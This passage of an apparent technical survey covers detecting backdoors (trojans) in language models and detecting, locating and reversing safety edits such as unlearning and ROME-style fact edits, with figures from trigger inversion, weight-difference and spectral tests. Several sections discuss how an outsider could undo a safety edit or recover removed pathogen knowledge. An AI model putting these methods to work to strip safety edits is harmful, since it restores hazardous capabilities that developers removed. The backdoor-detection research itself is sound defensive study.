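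The organisers scored each entry on how closely the model's output matched the target sentence when given the contestant's trigger, and on recall, which is how closely the contestant's triggers matched the wording of the planted ones. The winning team scored 0.987 for matching the target output and 0.167 for recall. Submitting random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have earned a recall of 0.14 to 0.17.

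The winners therefore learned almost nothing about the original triggers from their near-perfect control of the model. Many other strings also worked, and Maloyan and colleagues found that small changes to a planted trigger often produced one that forced the output more strongly. The contestants also had a complete list of the malicious outputs, which most real investigators would not have.

The same two goals are distinct for safety edits. Someone who wants a refusing model to comply needs only an input that works, and the winning team's search method came from research on jailbreaks. Learning what the developer targeted requires finding something closer to the planted trigger, which the contestants could not do. Their success at finding working inputs also carries over less well to edits that remove knowledge. They knew the exact sentence they wanted the model to produce, whereas a person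 seeking the removed biology does not have it to use as a target.

### Scanners for language models in 2026

Newer scanners try to avoid guessing the output. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that relies on three patterns. First, a trojaned model tends to memorise the examples that planted the trojan and, with suitable prompting, will repeat parts of them, sometimes including the trigger. Second, when the trigger is present, the model attends to it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the model's output becomes much less random. Third, a fragment or corrupted version of the trigger often works too. The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how well they show these signs.

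According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output trojans and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner was less reliable on six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, because their output varied. Microsoft acknowledges this limit and says the scanner may also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models.

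Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as about 20%. If almost all of the 395,000 text-generation checkpoints that Baser and colleagues counted on Hugging Face are clean, even a 1% rate would produce nearly 4,000 false alarms.

Khilar's method looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares each token's score s with that token's scores in a handful of clean fine-tunes of the same base, z = (s − mean) / standard deviation, and reports the token with the highest z. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, "ledger" ranked first of 49,152 tokens. Across two small language models, the top token was part of the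 real trigger for all 14 ordinary trojans.

The comparison with clean fine-tunes is essential because most of the raw score reflects how fine-tuning changes the base model regardless of the training data. When Khilar ranked all the tokens by raw score in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar tested a synthetic task on models of about half a billion parameters or fewer. An attacker who trained against the method defeated it without weakening the trojan.

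Some methods find phrases related to a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a Llama 2 model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two bars. The method's top suggestions included "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the trojan. A list of related phrases could still be enough for an outsider to identify the target of a safety edit, because such edits usually cover a subject rather than a specific phrase.

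### Natural trojans and false alarms

Clean models often react to accidental triggers. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojans" for unwanted behaviours that come from patterns in untampered training data. A classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass may use the grass to recognise them, and an attacker could exploit this like a planted trigger. One clean image classifier performed very differently on pictures of military facilities taken between eight and nine in the morning than on those taken at other times.

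Natural trojans cause false alarms because trigger inversion finds any small pattern that controls the output, whether or not anyone planted it. In object detection, some clean models had patches that changed the output more than half the time. A tool called Ex-Ray reduces such errors by working out which internal features normally distinguish two classes, such as the shape of the nose when the classes are two people. If a suspected trigger acts mainly through those features, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding Ex-Ray to a scanner called ABS improved overall accuracy by 17% to 41%.

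Ex-Ray works on image classes, and Reese and colleagues found very little research on natural trojans in language models. The unintended triggers in the Trojan Detection Challenge are a related problem, although that model did contain planted trojans. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words substituted for the planted trigger also produced harmful responses in trojaned models.

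Unedited language models also have knowledge gaps and refusals, which can be mistaken for safety edits just as natural trojans can be mistaken for planted ones. A model may fail questions about pathogens because it is small, its training data contained little biology, or the developer filtered the data before training. It may decline a request because its general training as an assistant made it cautious. A test based only on missing knowledge or unexpected refusals would flag these models as well as edited ones.

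### What carries over to safety edits

Someone looking for a safety edit has a better idea of where to look than someone looking for a trojan. Developers want to suppress a fairly predictable set of subjects, such as pathogens, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and public question sets like WMDP cover several of them. The edit is also meant to have a visible effect when someone asks about those subjects, whereas a trojan is meant to go unnoticed in testing. Few developers have a reason to disguise the change in the weights, so tricks that defeat trojan detectors are less of a concern. The proofs that some backdoors are undetectable concern adversaries who construct weights in order to hide them.

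Knowing the trigger makes detection much easier. For each trojan from 40 language models, Reese and colleagues subtracted the average activation when the trojan was inactive from the average when it was active, then used the resulting direction to classify new inputs. The median AUC at the best layer was 0.993. An outsider could do the same with pathogen questions and ordinary questions, without searching for a trigger.

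But such a test would probably succeed on an unedited model too, because questions about pathogens differ from other questions in subject matter. To attribute the difference to an edit, the outsider has to know how the model would have responded without one. TrojAI's teams could learn this from hundreds of clean models, but nobody has published a comparable collection of language models labelled as having or lacking a safety edit.

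An outsider with a public base model could try applying known methods, such as RMU, to some copies, leaving others alone, and training a classifier to tell them apart. The conditions for using that classifier would be much like those of round 13, where the test models came from a different source. The outsider wouldn't know the developer's data and settings, and Reese and colleagues found that many detectors were extremely sensitive to changes in the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data. Making some 50 copies is manageable for a small model but very expensive for one with hundreds of billions of parameters.

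The unedited copies are also a problem because they lack the training that turned the base model into an assistant. Khilar's correlation of 0.78 shows that unrelated kinds of training can leave similar marks, so a classifier could mistake assistant training for a safety edit. The edited model should instead be compared with the original from before the safety edit, but outsiders usually don't have it. The labels are unclear too. Almost every assistant learns to refuse some requests, so assistants with more or less safety training don't form two distinct groups the way trojaned and clean models do.

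Some of the newer signs of a trojan may carry over to one kind of safety edit but not another. A model fine-tuned on written refusals might memorise and repeat them, as trojaned models repeat their poisoned examples. RMU and MEMIT don't train the model on written responses, so a memorisation test would be a poor way to detect either.

Finding a trojan has not made it easy to remove. When Khilar restored the base model's values for every weight the method had read, the trojan still worked 97% of the time, so those weights showed traces of the trojan but were not necessary to it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result for activations in models with one and eight billion parameters. Internal features that detected a trigger almost perfectly did not necessarily control the response, although removing certain features from the residual stream did suppress the response.

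Knowing a working trigger helps remove a trojan. The DBS team used the triggers it had recovered to cut the success rate of trojans from 98.7% to 5.8%. Reese and colleagues still regard complete removal as unsolved, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains. That standard makes sense for a defender, since a trojan that works one time in twenty may still be dangerous. For someone trying to undo a safety edit, recovering most of the suppressed knowledge may be enough, even if part of the edit survives.

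## Does a single released checkpoint show that it was edited?

The trojan detectors with the best scores had clean models to learn from or a fixed behaviour to search for. An outsider with only the edited checkpoint has the released matrix W′ = W + ΔW and, as the two-by-two example showed, cannot tell which of infinitely many possible originals is W. Assuming that the edit has rank one still leaves infinitely many candidates, because a 4,096 × 4,096 rank-one matrix can vary in 8,191 independent ways, and each choice of ΔW gives a different W.

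To detect an edit, the outsider needs some expectation of what unedited weights look like. Let P be the probability distribution of unedited matrices and Q the distribution of edited ones. If the two kinds are equally common, no test of a single matrix can be right more often than

½ + ½ d(P, Q)

where d is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of matrices. When the distributions are identical, d is 0 and the best test is a coin toss. When they never overlap, d is 1 and a perfect test exists. Exact unlearning aims for a d of zero. Ordinary safety edits don't, but the outsider still has to know P to take advantage of the gap. For large language models P is close to unknowable, because a developer usually trains such a model once and nobody has a population of unedited copies to measure.

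### How strong must an edit be to stand out?

Random-matrix theory gives an exact prediction for the simplest case, a matrix of independent random numbers. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) derives how adding a low-rank matrix changes the singular values of a large random matrix. Singular values are sensible to examine because rotating the residual stream changes most of the entries in a weight matrix but none of its singular values.

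Take a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix whose entries are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. Let s = 0.02 × √4,096 = 1.28. The singular values spread from nearly zero up to 2s = 2.56 and stop there. Now add a rank-one edit θuvᵀ, where θ is its strength and u and v are directions of length one. In the limit of large matrices, the largest singular value of the sum is:

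θ + s²/θ if θ is above s, and 2s otherwise

The singular vectors for this value may point partly along the edit. Their squared cosine with u and v is 1 − s²/θ² if θ is above s, and zero otherwise.

| Strength of the edit, θ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.56 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.59 | 0.27 |
| 2.0 | 2.82 | 0.59 |
| 4.0 | 4.41 | 0.90 |

An edit weaker than 1.28 doesn't shift the largest singular values, and the leading singular vectors don't reveal its direction. At a strength of 2, one singular value separates from the rest, and its vectors lie about 40 degrees from the edit's. That edit changes a typical weight by only about 0.0005, or 2% of the standard deviation, so no single weight looks odd. SVD can detect the edit because its millions of tiny changes follow the same pattern.

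These illustrative numbers were calculated from the published formulas, not measured on a safety edit. They also apply to an outsider who doesn't know which directions to check. Someone who suspects a particular u and v can compute uᵀW′v, which equals uᵀWv + θ. In the random matrix, uᵀWv has a standard deviation of 0.02, so even an edit of strength 0.1 would stand out by five standard deviations. An outsider who suspects a biology edit could get candidate directions by running the model on pathogen questions. In a trained model, however, pretraining on biology text has already shaped these directions, so uᵀWv could be large without any edit.

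The spectral test has the same problem with trained weights. The theorem assumes that the unedited matrix has no outliers, but training repeatedly pushes weights along directions that recur in the data, which gives the matrix large singular values even without an edit. A singular value of 2.82 produced by an edit does not stand out if dozens of the others are larger.

The threshold also depends on the whole spectrum of the unedited matrix, which the outsider doesn't know. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give the contrasting case of a random orthogonal matrix, whose singular values all equal 1. Any edit to this matrix, however weak, leaves an outlier. An edit of strength 0.1 moves the largest singular value to 1.05 and the smallest to 0.95. A threshold appears only when the singular values thin out gradually towards the edge of the spectrum, as they do in the matrix of independent entries.

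The theorem also assumes that the edit's directions are independent of W. Real edits break this assumption, since ROME computes its change from W and from the keys of ordinary text. Even a genuine outlier would not show what caused it. *Cleave* (2026), a paper on removing refusals, points out that checks on a single matrix cannot distinguish malicious low-rank changes from benign low-rank fine-tuning. A merged LoRA that improved the model's French could leave the same kind of outlier as one that trained it to refuse.

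### Projection leaves a zero

An edit that projects a direction r, of length one, out of a matrix is much easier to see. Multiplying the edited matrix, W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W, on the left by rᵀ gives:

rᵀW′ = rᵀW − (rᵀr)rᵀW = rᵀW − rᵀW = 0

The result is zero whatever W was, so the outsider doesn't need the original for comparison. The edit also makes one of the matrix's singular values zero.

The zero is more conspicuous in a rectangular matrix than in a square one. The second MLP matrix, which ProFS edits, is usually wider than it is tall, for instance with 4,096 outputs and 16,384 inputs. If its entries were independent with a standard deviation of 0.02, its smallest singular value would be near 1.28, by the formulas of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi. Projection would reduce one singular value to zero and leave the next smallest near 1.28. In a square matrix, the smallest singular values are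 already close to zero, so one more is easy to miss.

If the developer stores the weights in a common 16-bit format, rounding makes the length of rᵀW′ in the wide matrix a few thousandths instead of exactly zero, which is still far below 1.28. This calculation is also an illustration based on random entries, but the algebra guarantees a length of zero before rounding for any matrix.

A developer who projects the same direction out of several matrices leaves a stronger mark. For matrices W′₁, W′₂ and so on, the outsider can add up the products:

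S = W′₁W′₁ᵀ + W′₂W′₂ᵀ + …

Then rᵀSr is zero, because it is the sum of the squared lengths of rᵀW′₁, rᵀW′₂ and the rest, all of which are zero. So r is the direction that S shrinks most, and a standard eigenvector calculation can find it without any guess about the subject. If a direction gave zero with one square matrix by accident, it would be unlikely to give zero with all the others.

An outsider who has found r can interpret it by multiplying it by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score for each token, a common method described in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026). The highest-scoring tokens suggest what the direction contributes to the output. For a ProFS edit to GPT-2, they would be mostly swear words and insults. An outsider can thus learn from a single checkpoint both that this kind of edit was made and what it targeted.

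Zeros can also have causes other than a safety edit. For example, subtracting each column's average from a matrix leaves a zero along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and this is harmless in models that later subtract the average anyway. Fine-tuning after an edit can also refill the direction and remove the zero. Some audits of downloaded models already check for a collapsed smallest singular value, but *Cleave* notes that they fail when the projection is incomplete.

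### What a missing base model costs

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, ran something close to a controlled test of how much a detector loses without a base model. Their method, WeightWatch, flags unusual inputs while a fine-tuned model is running:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. Do this for the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, the second MLP matrix and the output matrix of the attention block (the part of a layer that moves information between tokens).
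2. Apply SVD to each difference and keep its 20 strongest output directions, which makes 40 per layer.
3. Run the model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine between it and the activations at any token.
4. Flag any new input that falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

The method needs no examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect, and its false alarms become rarer with use. If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the nth one has a 1/n chance each of setting a new high and a new low in a given direction. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after a million conversations the limit is roughly 0.26%.

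Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on five trojaned models that Rando and colleagues had made by poisoning the human feedback used in training. The models refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present. They then repeated the test without the base model, applying SVD directly to the fine-tuned matrices. To give this version a better chance, Zhong and Raghunathan ignored the most extreme 0.01% of cosines at each end when setting the normal ranges, which made the detector more sensitive.

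| Model | Triggered prompts flagged with the base model | Triggered prompts flagged from the weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 41.2% |
| 4 | 100% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| False alarms on ordinary conversations | Under 2% | About 10% |

With the base model, WeightWatch detected almost every triggered prompt in all five models. Without the base model, it worked perfectly on two models but failed on two others, where it flagged triggered prompts less often than ordinary ones. Waiting for the full response raised the detection rate to 43.1% for the fourth model, but only to 7.4% for the first.

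Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that noise left over from the models' random starting weights caused most of the failures. The spectral example suggests a related explanation. The 20 strongest directions of a complete matrix mainly reflect pretraining, and a change made in fine-tuning appears among them only if it is strong or happens to lie along a direction that was already strong. Two of the five trojans evidently met one of these conditions, but an outsider with a single checkpoint can't know in advance whether the edit they are looking for does.

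WeightWatch also detects a hidden behaviour only when it is used, so someone has to supply an input that triggers it. This is less of a problem for a safety edit, because pathogen questions are easy to write, and the method does flag questions on unlearned subjects when it has the base model. However, the results for the weights-only version are for trojans, and that version might flag pathogen questions in an unedited model too, because they differ from everyday conversations.

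Work from 2026 on tampering with refusals also shows the advantage of having a reference. Hurtado found that comparing a Qwen model with a reference model caught an edit that a fixed threshold on activations missed. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) uses a two-stage check. The first stage, which needs no reference, measures the separation between the clusters that safety training creates in the activations. It missed a version of Gemma 2 9B whose refusals someone had removed, because the edit had rotated the refusal direction but left the clusters separated. The second stage compares the refusal direction with a baseline and is designed to catch such rotations.

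*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* likewise starts from the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), however, argues that structural or behavioural signs may be informative even without a trusted model for comparison, and that a small modification may still be detectable.

### Traces in answers to unrelated questions

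A model's behaviour can also show that it was edited. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* that a classifier can often recognise an unlearned model from its answers to questions unrelated to what it unlearned. They took four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters and made versions of each that had unlearned the hazardous material in WMDP.

Some versions used RMU. Others used negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes an unwanted answer less likely than it was in the original model. If π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer and π₀ is the original's probability, NPO minimises:

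L = (2/β) log(1 + (π/π₀)^β)

The loss shrinks towards zero as π falls, so training pushes the answer's probability down less strongly once the answer has become unlikely. The parameter β controls how soon that happens.

The classifier is a small two-layer neural network. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* describes two kinds of input for it. One is the text of an answer, which a separate language model first converts into a vector. The other is the tested model's final activations, the vectors from which it computes next-token probabilities. An outsider with the weights can obtain either. The training data consists of answers from the original and unlearned versions of the same model, half to WMDP questions and half to questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

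NPO was easy to detect because it degrades a model's writing even on unrelated subjects. For Zephyr-7B, the smallest model, text alone gave an accuracy of 99% to 100%. RMU is subtler. On MMLU questions, text from the RMU version of Zephyr-7B gave 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance, while text from the RMU version of Yi-34B gave 96%. Using activations instead of text generally gave an accuracy above 90% on unrelated questions for every model.

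Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. But Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, a leaderboard that includes the paper's results, lists 76.9% for Qwen2.5-14B, slightly below the 78.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Yi-34B is also only one example of a larger model, so its high score could be due to other features of Yi as well as its size.

The choice of training questions made a great difference to the text classifier, as the RMU results show.

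| Model and training questions | Accuracy on WMDP | Accuracy on MMLU | Accuracy on UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, WMDP and MMLU | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WMDP only | 95.5% | 51.8% | 55.2% |
| Yi-34B, WMDP and MMLU | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% |

UltraChat, a collection of everyday conversations, was not used in the training. A classifier trained only on answers to hazardous questions learned to recognise the incoherent text that RMU produces there, which did not help it classify answers to other questions. It also had to be trained on unrelated answers before it could detect the faint differences in them.

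To find out where those differences come from, Chen and colleagues collected activations on unrelated questions, centred them, and used SVD to find their main directions of variation. They report that the final-layer activations of NPO models had shifted along the leading direction. RMU models showed no such shift in the final layer, but they did in an earlier MLP layer. In Yi-34B the shift appeared in three neighbouring layers. This is expected, since RMU changes only a few layers. The classifier still succeeds on the final activations because it can combine them nonlinearly.

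These accuracies are for single answers, and an outsider can collect as many answers as they like. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 answers from a classifier that is right 67.6% of the time would be correct in more than 99.9% of cases. In practice the errors would not be independent, since a classifier that misjudges a model's ordinary style may make the same error on every answer. Collecting more answers would then make the wrong verdict look more certain.

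The main obstacle for an outsider with one checkpoint is getting training data. The classifier learned from the original and unlearned versions of the same model, and someone who had the original could simply subtract its weights from the released ones. The outsider has to train on other public models, unlearning some copies, and hope that the classifier transfers. Chen and colleagues describe transfer between their models as strong for RMU and activations. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports that classifiers trained on Zephyr, Qwen and Yi transferred reasonably well, but those trained on Llama transferred poorly, apparently because they relied on features peculiar to that model.

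Transfer between models is also an easier test than the one an outsider faces, because the same researchers had used the same two methods to unlearn the same material from every model. The classifier has only two categories, original and unlearned, so, like a trojan classifier, it might mistake other fine-tuning for a safety edit.

### Which subject is missing?

An outsider who suspects an edit can try to work out its target by comparing the model's knowledge of different subjects. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a readout to estimate whether a model recognises an item of knowledge, even if the model doesn't state it. In Gemma 2 9B, the unlearning method RMU lowered the recognition score from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for items the model had never known.

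Another run removed only cybersecurity knowledge. The cybersecurity score dropped to 0.34, below the 0.42 for unknown cybersecurity items, while biology kept a score of 0.68 and chemistry 0.51. Someone with only the edited checkpoint could see that cybersecurity was unusually weak and guess that a developer had removed that knowledge.

The hint is far from conclusive. Biology had fallen from 0.91 and chemistry from 0.76, so the damage spread well beyond the target, and RMU models from other developers lost even more outside the intended subject. Filtering the pretraining data could leave a similar gap. The result also depends on the kind of edit. Recognition was still 0.90 on a model with circuit breakers, which disrupt harmful answers without erasing the knowledge. An outsider would see no gap in that model's knowledge, only a difference between what it recognises and what it will say.

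For single facts, researchers have tried to expose edits by using a matrix's weaker singular directions and by splitting the question into unusual tokens. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) report the most precise results on identifying a target. They assume that a developer has unlearned something and test whether an attacker can tell what it was, using a method called Forensic Unlearning Membership Attacks (FUMA).

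In *FUMA*, a draft of the same paper, Mou, Deepak and colleagues made Llama 2 7B unlearn a single question and its answer. In some cases the question was about the invented authors in TOFU, whom the model had learned about through fine-tuning. In others it was about real public figures, whom the model had learned about in pretraining. The unlearning method, gradient difference, raises the model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on the chosen answer while keeping the loss low on others. They trained the change into a LoRA adapter over 600 passes.

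The attacker receives the unlearned model and a list of questions without answers, one of which is the target. The main experiment used 101 models and lists of five questions, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The other four questions in each list came either from any subject or from the same subject as the target.

| How the attacker chooses | Correct, any subject | Correct, same subject |
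|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 reads the model's answers and picks the most suspicious | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| The highest loss on the question | 19.8% | 14.8% |
| The largest gradient | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| The highest ratio of adapter gradient to other gradients | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The model's answers showed almost no sign of the edit, because it replaced the forgotten answer with a plausible one. The loss was no more useful, since some questions are harder to predict than others. The gradient measures how sharply the loss would change with small changes to the weights. Mou and colleagues suggest that unlearning raises the loss on one question but not on neighbouring ones, which creates a steep bump in the loss around the target. They checked this by estimating the curvature of the loss, which was no different at the target than elsewhere before unlearning but noticeably greater there afterwards.

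The adapter ratio still found the target 98% of the time when there were 1,000 candidates. When the attacker had no shortlist, the test first picked the three most likely topics and then searched all their questions. It found the right question among 2,878 in 27 of 30 models. Detection became easier when more was unlearned: unlearning 20 questions on one topic instead of one increased the true target's lead over the runner-up about twentyfold. A safety edit that covers a whole subject might therefore leave a clearer trace than one that removes a single fact, if the developer uses a similar method.

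However, FUMA's best result depends on knowing the adapter. If G is the gradient with respect to the matrix W₀ + BA, the gradients with respect to B and A are GAᵀ and BᵀG. These keep only the part of G along the directions that the unlearning used, which is probably why they identify the target so clearly. If the developer has merged the adapter into the weights, an outsider has neither A nor B, so they can compute G but not the ratio.

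Mou and colleagues argue that their results should extend to full fine-tuning because changing the adapter's rank made no difference. But adapters of every rank they tested were separate from the other weights, and they leave full fine-tuning to future work. Gradients in the layers without adapters identified the target 32.7% of the time, better than chance but far below 99%. Comparing the loss with the original model's raised the loss test to 49.3%, but the stranger doesn't have the original.

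FUMA also cannot show that an edit took place. It ranks whatever questions the attacker supplies, so some question comes first even in a model that has never unlearned anything. A large lead might suggest an edit, but the lead is small in a merged checkpoint, where the plain gradient test scored the true target on average 4% to 8% below the closest other question.

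## Can the original behaviour be recovered from the edited checkpoint alone?

An outsider may be able to undo an edit without finding out what it targeted. Youssef and colleagues showed this for edits that replace one fact with another. A single operation on the edited matrix brought back the model's original answer in 63% to 94% of cases, depending on the model, but didn't recover the original weights. Nearly all the evidence concerns edits to single facts, and much less is known about edits to refusals or broad hazardous knowledge.

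### Dropping the strongest pieces

Bottom-rank approximation leaves out the k strongest pieces in the SVD of the edited matrix and keeps the rest:

σₖ₊₁uₖ₊₁vₖ₊₁ᵀ + σₖ₊₂uₖ₊₂vₖ₊₂ᵀ + …

The outsider replaces W′ with this sum and runs the model as usual. The method needs no training and no information about the edit except which matrix contains it.

Removing the largest few singular components of the edited weight matrix recovers the original behaviour only if the edit is unusually strong. ROME's single rank-one change has to outweigh whatever else the model has learned about the subject, and the edited model tends to assign too high a probability to the new answer. If the change is strong enough to stand out from the rest of the spectrum, it appears among the largest components and is removed with them.

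To check this, Youssef and colleagues compared each piece's direction with the true edit's. In GPT2-XL, the strongest piece matched the edit almost exactly, with a cosine of 0.98. In GPT-J, the first piece had a cosine of 0.77 and the second 0.45. No single piece matched well in Llama 3 8B, where the first four had cosines between 0.20 and 0.37, so undoing the edit in that model should require removing several pieces.

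They then tested the method on 310 ROME edits to each of four models, one edit at a time. The facts came from CounterFact, a standard collection of false replacement facts, and covered 31 kinds of relation, such as a person's employer or native language.

| Model | Original answer restored with k = 1 | Original answer restored with the best k | Best k | Edited answer still given at the best k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
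| GPT2-XL | 87% | 94% | 11 | 1% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 80% | 14 | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 80% | 15 | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32% | 63% | 13 | 26% |

An outsider couldn't choose the best k in this way, because doing so requires the original model's answers for comparison. This hardly matters for ROME edits, since dropping 15 pieces from every model gives results within 1.3 percentage points of the best.

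The method also moved the models' full output probabilities back towards the originals. Dropping 15 pieces reduced the KL divergence (which is zero when two probability distributions are identical) from 6.04 to 0.01 in GPT2-XL, but only from 8.99 to 1.53 in Qwen. Llama 3 did about as well on six tests of general language ability after the reversal as it had with the edit in place.

The accuracy figures probably overstate recovery, because they count an answer as restored if its first token matches the original's. For the prompt "Malha, in", GPT-J originally continued with "the state of São" and after reversal with "the north of the country". Both begin with "the", so this counts as a success, although the model gave a different location. Llama 3 originally continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets" and after reversal with "for the New York Jets". Youssef and colleagues describe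 such answers as semantically close, but someone looking for a suppressed fact needs the right one.

### Why the answer can return without the weights

Removing an edit doesn't necessarily restore the original matrix, as the two-by-two example from the first section shows. Dropping the stronger of the released matrix's two pieces leaves the rows (0.2, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.8), while the original rows were (4, 0) and (0, −2). For the key (1, 2), the remaining matrix gives (−0.6, 1.2), which matches neither the original output, (4, −4), nor the edited one, (9, 6).

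Large matrices lose something too. Write the edit as θuvᵀ, where u and v have length one, and suppose that θ is far larger than any singular value of W. The strongest piece then takes in the whole edit, and dropping it leaves approximately:

(I − uuᵀ)W(I − vvᵀ)

This is the original matrix without its output along u or its response to inputs along v. Even in the ideal case, the method deletes a little of the original along with the edit, including part of its response to the subject.

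The original answer can still return because the model doesn't depend entirely on that one response. A subject's key usually lies only partly along v, and other layers may carry the same fact. But if the missing response was needed, the model gives neither the edited answer nor the original one. This may be why the method removes edited answers more reliably than it restores original ones. At the best k for GPT-J, 2% of the edited answers remained and only 80% of the original ones returned. In the other 18% of cases, the model gave a different answer.

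### Quieter edits and larger batches

ROME edits are easy to reverse because each one is a single strong change to one matrix. Youssef and colleagues also tried methods that alter five or six matrices, and dropped the same number of pieces from each. They tested MEMIT and AlphaEdit with single edits, 1,000 edits in one batch, and 1,000 edits in ten successive batches.

| Method and model | One edit | One batch of 1,000 | Ten batches of 100 |
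|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | Not tested | Not tested | 81% (k = 750) |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | Not tested | 59% (k = 105) | 59% (k = 125) |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 75% (k = 54) | 67% (k = 490) | Not tested |
| MEMIT, Qwen 2.5 7B | 55% (k = 33) | 47% (k = 1,065) | 49% (k = 565) |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 81% (k = 475) | 81% (k = 550) | 81% (k = 465) |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 64% (k = 2,162) | 63% (k = 1,065) | 62% (k = 1,165) |

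Large batches of edits were not much harder to reverse than single ones. The number of pieces that must be removed is a bigger obstacle. AlphaEdit restricts its changes to directions that ordinary facts barely use, so its edits don't dominate the matrix. Reversing a single AlphaEdit change to Llama 3 required removing 2,162 pieces from each matrix, more than half of the 4,096 available. General ability was tested only after removing 15 pieces from one matrix, so the tests don't show whether a model remains useful after losing more than 2,000 from each.

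An outsider who doesn't know how the developer made the edit also has little basis for choosing k, the number of pieces to drop, between 1 and 2,000. MEND, a method that trains a separate network to predict the weight change for each edit, puts most of the edit in the strongest piece. Dropping that piece restored 71% of GPT-J's original answers, but dropping a second one reduced the figure to 11%.

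### Telling edited weights from unedited ones

The same operation gives a rough test for whether someone has edited a matrix. If a few strong pieces contain an edit, dropping them should change the model's output more than in an unedited model, even on unrelated text. Youssef and colleagues took 100 passages from Wikipedia, had each model continue them by five tokens for every k from 0 to 15, and counted the different continuations for each passage.

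Unedited GPT-J produced 1.37 different continuations on average, compared with 2.46 after a ROME edit. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.36 and 1.84. An outsider can run the test without suspecting a particular fact or having the original model, but would still need to know what count to expect from an unedited matrix. The published averages cover only ROME and include no threshold or error rate.

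A ROME edit leaves a second clue because it adds a multiple of one vector to every column of the matrix. In the two GPT models, more than 80% of these multiples had the same sign, so the edit shifted most columns in the same direction and made them more alike. In GPT2-XL, the average cosine similarity between the edited matrix's columns rose from 0.00009 to between 0.006 and 0.018, depending on the relation. This was far above the value for any unedited layer, so an outsider could find the edited layer by comparing layers within one checkpoint.

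The signal disappears in Llama 3, where about half the multiples are positive and half negative, so their effects on the average cancel out. ROME uses the same formula in both cases. A test that works almost perfectly on one family of models can therefore fail on another, and an outsider with a single unfamiliar checkpoint would have no warning of this.

### Naming the inserted answer

EditScope, the other main method from Youssef and colleagues, is designed to identify the new answer that an editor put into a matrix. It feeds the model the same five meaningless tokens every time and swaps in a different edited matrix, so the matrix, rather than the text, is the input that varies. Training adjusts other weights in one layer until the model outputs the answer that each edit inserted.

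EditScope was trained on 600 edited matrices whose inserted answers were known. On new matrices, it identified the inserted answer 88% to 99% of the time for ROME and a close variant of it. Its accuracy was still 85% to 99% for kinds of relation that were not in the training set. It also worked on MEND edits (over 99%) and on MEMIT edits to Qwen (91%), but less well on MEMIT edits to Mistral (66%). Its accuracy on AlphaEdit was only 2% to 3%, probably because AlphaEdit doesn't make the model as overconfident in its new answer.

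The accuracy depends on where those 600 matrices came from. The paper describes them as single-fact edits to the model under test, which implies that each one is the same original matrix plus a different edit. Making such a set requires the original matrix, which someone with only the released checkpoint doesn't have. Someone who was given the 600 matrices could get close to the original by averaging them, because that would dilute each edit 600-fold.

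An outsider could instead make copies of the released matrix, add a new edit with a known answer to each, and train EditScope to identify the new answers. Each copy would still contain the unknown edit, but the published experiments don't test whether EditScope would then identify that edit's answer. They do show that an edited matrix contains enough information to identify the inserted answer, given the right training data.

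The same limit applies to a simpler classifier that predicts which kind of relation an edit changed, because it also learned from labelled edits to the model under test. Choosing among 30 relations, it was right 65% of the time on GPT2-XL and 27% on Llama 3, compared with about 4% for guessing.

EditScope also doesn't identify the subject of the edit or the answer that the edit replaced. That information would be more useful to someone studying a safety edit.

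### Undoing some edits and keeping others

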